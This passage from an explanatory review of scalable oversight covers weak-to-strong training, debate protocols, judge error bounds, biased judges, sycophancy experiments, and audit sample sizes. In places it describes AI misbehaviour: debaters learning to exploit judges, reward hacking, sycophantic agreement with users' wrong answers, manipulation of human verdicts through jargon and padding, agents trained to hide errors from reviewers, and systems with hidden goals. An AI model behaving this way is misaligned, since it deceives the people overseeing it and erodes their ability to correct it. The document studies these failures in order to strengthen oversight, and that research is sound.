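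Later work gets more out of good labels by using them to judge or produce less reliable ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether each of the supervisor's labels was right. They trained this network on correct labels for a different set of questions in the same format. Training the 13-billion-weight student only on the labels the network rated most likely to be right raised its score from 74.7% to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. The filter worked much less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

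*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 good preference labels to train a simple classifier, which then labelled the training data. Training on the classifier's labels worked about as well as training directly on between 1,000 and 2,500 good labels.

Experts can also supply labels by ruling out wrong answers, which is easier than identifying the right one. A cardiologist may not know the correct diagnosis but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such labels. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the experts rule out the model's answer on 10% of questions, the model is wrong on about 30%. This works only if the experts choose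 randomly among the wrong options. If they tend to overlook the most convincing wrong answer, the estimate will overstate the model's accuracy.

### Whether small models err like people

Small models are a reasonable stand-in for people who make mistakes because a task is too hard for them, since both do well on easy cases and poorly on hard ones. They are a much worse stand-in for people whose mistakes come from shared habits of judgement, such as trusting a confident tone.

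One reason, according to Burns and colleagues, is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a very capable student would probably be good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person would be wrong. Nothing in pretraining teaches it to predict the mistakes of one particular small model. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in these experiments, but with human supervisors the trend could reverse, because larger models predict people better. In Li and Cai's terms, a student can represent more of a person's errors and so would inherit more of them. Christiano and colleagues feared that a model would learn to predict what a person would say in this way, and called such a model a human simulator.

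The experiments may also make it too easy to draw out what the student knows. The pretraining text probably included many questions like those in the tests, with good human answers. A system that surpasses people would have skills that no human text demonstrates, and weak labels might not be enough to draw those out. Burns and colleagues found some evidence against this worry in an image experiment, where a student pretrained without classification labels still did much better than the old image classifier that supervised it.

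Human supervisors have advantages too. They can leave a case unlabelled when they don't know the answer, instead of mislabelling it, and they can check their work or use aids such as debates between AI systems. Some of their errors are just slips, which do little harm.

The published PGR figures are probably too optimistic for human oversight, especially where raters rely on the same shortcut. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which eight- or nine-year-old children would supervise a strong model. Adults could then check the results. EleutherAI points out that if a system surpasses every available supervisor, developers would still need a source of correct answers more reliable than ordinary human judgement to find out whether it had learned the right rule.

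## Oversight protocols that allow for a mistaken judge

A strong model trained on weak labels can learn any error its supervisor makes consistently. Developers can improve the labels, for instance by giving the judge more help. They can also accept that some labels will stay wrong and try to design the process so that those labels can't make the result unsafe. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh makes a similar distinction between strengthening the supervisor and getting good behaviour out of imperfect labels, and suggests that researchers combine the two approaches and test them against each other.

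### Helping the judge with debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Suppose one system claims that a 5,000-line program is secure. Its opponent names a function it considers unsafe, the first system defends the function, and the dispute narrows until the judge only has to decide whether one line checks the length of a password, without reading the rest of the program. Training rewards each system for winning, which should favour honesty if lies are harder to defend than to refute. This can fail if a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw its opponent can't find.

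Experiments with human judges are mildly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results with AI judges were mixed, and most showed no comparable gain.

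*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cautions that most positive results for debate come from experiments that deny the judge the source material. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative techniques such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

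Debate may still improve training. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that models trained with debate are less likely to exploit their judge than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. They also describe a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### Judges who know the AI's answer

A judge often knows which answer the AI system prefers and expects that answer to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people catch errors under those conditions. They told participants that a model was correct most of the time, but not always.

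In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an OpenAI chat model for as long as they liked. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers.

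Of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, people answered 72 correctly, although in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. But judging by the overall score, they also rejected the model's answer on about 18% of the questions it had got right, and so lost more correct answers than they gained.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, however, it helped on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight.

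In the second experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer. That group scored 73% and the other group 74%. A separate group of ten people who researched without AI help scored 73%.

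Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among later participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues caution that these results cover only two simple protocols and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The models are also old, but the danger of deferring to a model grows as models improve. A judge who always accepts the answers of a model that is right 99% of the time will be wrong on only 1% of questions but will never catch an error, so the oversight is worthless despite the judge's high accuracy.

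### Letting the challenger overwrite the judge

In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving, now at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed a version of debate for judges who remain wrong about some things. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction β of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

One AI system, the proposer, argues that a claim is true, and another, the challenger, tries to refute it. The challenger also picks a set containing at most a fraction β of all questions. When the judge answers a question from this set, the challenger may replace the answer with any other.

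If the judge's errors all fit within β, the challenger can correct them all, so a false claim can't win because of the judge's mistakes. But the challenger can also overwrite correct answers, so a true claim loses if its support depends on a few of them. Irving concludes that, with debaters of unlimited ability, the proposer can win if and only if some argument for the claim survives every possible set of errors up to β.

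Suppose the pharmacy wants to know how often a new chatbot breaks the policy, and the judge would mark 3% of its replies as violations. With β = 1%, the challenger can turn another 1% of the verdicts into violations, for a total of 4%, so the claim "fewer than 5% of replies break the policy" survives. The claim "fewer than 3.5% of replies break the policy" loses, although it may be true. The claim "no reply breaks the policy" would lose even if the judge had found no violations.

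The guarantee doesn't depend on the pattern of the judge's errors. With β set to 1%, it holds even if the judge misses every dose written in words, provided such replies make up at most 1% of the total. The challenger has the same power as an adversary who chooses which labels to flip, so a claim that survives the challenger would also survive the judge's real errors. But the company has to choose β correctly. Doses written in words made up 15% of the employee's first twenty replies, so a β of 1% would have been far too low.

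The challenger's set has to cover every possible question, so it is too large to write down. Irving's solution is to freeze a copy of the challenger after it receives the claim. During the debate, the copy decides for each question whether the challenger may overwrite the answer. Developers reset the copy after every question to keep its decisions consistent, and test it on random questions to check that it allows overwriting on no more than a fraction β of questions.

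The frozen copy would have to work out a great deal before the debate starts, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this. Real debaters also have limited computing power, so the challenger could use only sets of questions it can describe efficiently. This limit may matter less for systematic errors, which often have short descriptions, such as "doses written in words".

### Which questions the limit counts

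A judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions may be wrong on most of the questions that come up in a debate. Suppose the judge accepts every confident false claim about drug interactions, and such claims come up in 1% of ordinary questions. A proposer trained to win will learn to rest its arguments on them. If they eventually come up in 70% of the questions the judge sees, the judge will be wrong at least 70% of the time.

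The protocol's effect then depends on which questions β refers to:

| β = 1% of | What the challenger may overwrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Every answer about confident falsehoods on drug interactions, although they make up 70% of the debate's questions | The judge's errors can't rescue a false claim |
| Questions in trained debates | Only 1% of the debate's questions | Most of the judge's errors stand, and a false claim can win |

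In the second row, the assumption about the judge is false because the judge is wrong on far more than 1% of those questions. Irving points out that developers can always find out what trained debaters ask, but may not know the ordinary mix of questions. The limit on the judge's errors remains an assumption whichever mix they use.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could choose β. Measuring a judge's error rate requires correct answers, but for many important questions, people have no better answers than the judge's.

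Irving suggests two ways to choose β. For some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time can give more accurate answers than the judge, and comparing the judge with them gives some idea of β, provided that developers also know the mix of questions. Otherwise, developers could raise β until the system stops making useful progress, and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this isn't a great option. It finds the largest β that still allows useful progress, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate. If progress stops when β reaches 2% and the judge is wrong on 3% of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply.

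Dai also objects that the questions that decide a particular claim may be extremely rare. The example is a judge that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the challenger can overwrite every answer relevant to it, because those answers concern a tiny fraction of all programs. The proposer then loses unless it can prove its claim without the judge.

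The same thing would happen in a debate about whether two particular medicines are safe together. Questions about that pair are a negligible share of everything people ask, so the challenger could overwrite all of them. This assumes the challenger picks its set after seeing the claim, as it does in Irving's version with the frozen copy. Irving's reply doesn't address the objection, which seems serious to me. The protocol works well for claims about averages over many cases, such as how often a chatbot breaks a policy, but many important claims are about one case.

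### Counting errors within the argument

One way around Dai's objection is to limit the share of errors among the questions that an argument uses. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study calculations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers they rely on change. They prove that a person can verify such a calculation by checking a small sample of the answers, without a second AI system as challenger. They suggest that developers could make more tasks robust in this way by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people.

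*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to debate. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. The proposer lists 66 such papers. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are bad, and a random check finds a bad one about a quarter of the time. Eleven random checks would find at least one bad paper about 96% of the time.

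If the proposer lists only 50 papers, a single bad one makes the claim false, and the challenger might have to check them all to find it. Under the new protocol, the proposer also loses if the challenger shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

The saving is much larger when the papers rest on further claims. If each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, three levels deep, there are 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom. If every level has the same margin as the 66 papers, one debate that follows a single path down has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate about 190 times is enough for a 95% chance of catching it.

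These calculations assume that the judge recognises a bad paper when it checks one. If the judge misses half of the bad papers, each check is half as likely to find one. If all 17 share a flaw that the judge can't see, no number of checks will help, and neither will rephrasing the question or asking colleagues with the same training. Counting errors within the argument deals with Dai's rare questions, but only if the judge is fairly reliable on them.

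### Telling the model who is judging

Another approach is to leave the faulty labels in the training data but tell the model where they came from. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the judge to each training example. When they use the trained model, they describe a better judge than any in the training data. A model that can predict what a particular judge would approve, as the human simulator does, might also be able to predict what a better judge would approve.

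One experiment trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant. Each example had a label such as "moderate conservative". The model was then asked for "unbiased" writing, a label that never appeared in training. An AI grader compared how the model responded to matching requests from opposite political sides.

| Training | Responses rated even-handed |
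|---|---|
| Slanted writing without labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted writing with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted writing with correct labels | 64.8% |
| No extra training | 82.0% |

The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the improvement came from the information in the labels, not just from the extra text. But the method undid slightly less than half of the damage from the slanted data. The grader was also from the same family as the model that wrote the training examples, which may have affected the scores.

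The other experiment tested sycophancy. A model had to decide whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. If the answer was wrong, correcting the user earned a reward of 1, and agreeing earned a reward of s. The value of s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and described how easily the evaluator was swayed. If all values of s are equally common, both responses earn the same on average, so a model that isn't given s has nothing to gain from correcting the user. A model that is given s can learn that correcting the user earns more than agreeing when s is below 1, meaning the evaluator is stricter.

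Harris and colleagues then told the model that its evaluator couldn't be swayed. The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions, and its accuracy was 73.8% rather than 51.5%. These are averages over nine training runs, three of which failed to reduce sycophancy.

The researchers could describe these biases accurately because they had created them. A company can't describe a bias it doesn't know about, such as its raters approving confident falsehoods. It could still ask for "a perfectly accurate judge", but these experiments don't show whether a model would then correct an error that none of its training descriptions mentioned.

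### Auditing with trusted labels

A company can look for unknown errors by having someone reliable check a random sample. If a fraction p of cases contain an error, a sample of n cases misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of cases with an error | Trusted labels for a 95% chance of finding one |
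|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the company checks 299 labels and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. Finding one error doesn't reveal a pattern, because a single missed dose looks like a slip. Three errors might be enough to notice that the missed doses are all written in words. If the error rate is 1%, the company needs to check about 630 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least three errors.

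The sample should come from the cases the system handles now, since training can change how often a fault appears. The labels also have to be right. If the auditor misses half the errors, the sample size needed at a 1% error rate doubles to 598.

### When nobody can supply trusted labels

For some tasks, no reliable auditor exists. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AISI, 2026) discusses plans to have AI agents do the research that makes later AI systems safe. The agents' work would feed into an estimate of how likely the next system is to pursue hidden goals. To make that estimate, someone has to judge, for example, how far the results of an honesty test on a small model apply to a much larger one.

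Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", because they have no clear criteria for success and people's judgements about them are systematically flawed. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here the decisive experiment would be to release a possibly dangerous system where it could cause serious harm and see what it does.

Training agents on reviewers' approval makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 research reports contain serious errors, and reviewers would notice 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the error rate falls from 10% to about 1%, but reviewers can't see the errors that remain. If they then audited 299 reports, they would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the agent was safe to rely on.

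Combining many reports doesn't necessarily help. If ten reports each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce more shared errors than human researchers do, because copies of an agent have the same weights and training data.

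Debate can break a hard judgement into easier ones, but experts will still disagree on some of those. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing protocols have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

One suggestion is to test oversight methods on tasks that have trusted labels. Non-experts could supervise work that experts can check, or agents could tackle research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Both tests would show whether a method catches errors that its judges can't see. Developers would still have to assume that the method works equally well on problems that nobody has solved.

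### When one error is too many

Even a correct estimate of the error rate may not be enough. A PAC guarantee limits the fraction of cases that a rule gets wrong, so it is an *average-case* guarantee. The rule can still get any particular case wrong, including the most important one, whereas a *worst-case* guarantee covers every case.

An average error rate may be an acceptable standard for a chatbot that explains medicines, if the company can correct mistakes afterwards, but not for an AI system that could cause a disaster with a single action. If such a system makes a catastrophic error once in 10,000 decisions, and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in its first 10,000 decisions. Keeping the chance below 1% over a million decisions would require an error rate of about one in 100 million. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, an audit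 would need about 300 million trusted labels and would have to find no catastrophic errors.

The true risk may be higher, because an attacker can search for the rare cases that a system gets wrong. AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* notes that continuing to train a system while it is in use limits only its average error, and that some debate protocols likewise guarantee honesty only in most cases.

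The protocol of Li and colleagues improves on this because it gives the challenger a good chance of exposing any individual false claim. However, this worst-case guarantee holds only if the judge's answers are right. Irving's protocol allows for wrong answers wherever they occur, but only up to β, and nobody knows how to measure β for questions that people can't answer reliably.

AISI lists two other possibilities as open problems. Developers might be able to check an AI system's proposed actions before it carries them out, or restrict what it can do when oversight fails. Restrictions could limit the damage from an error that no judge recognises, provided developers know which actions to restrict.
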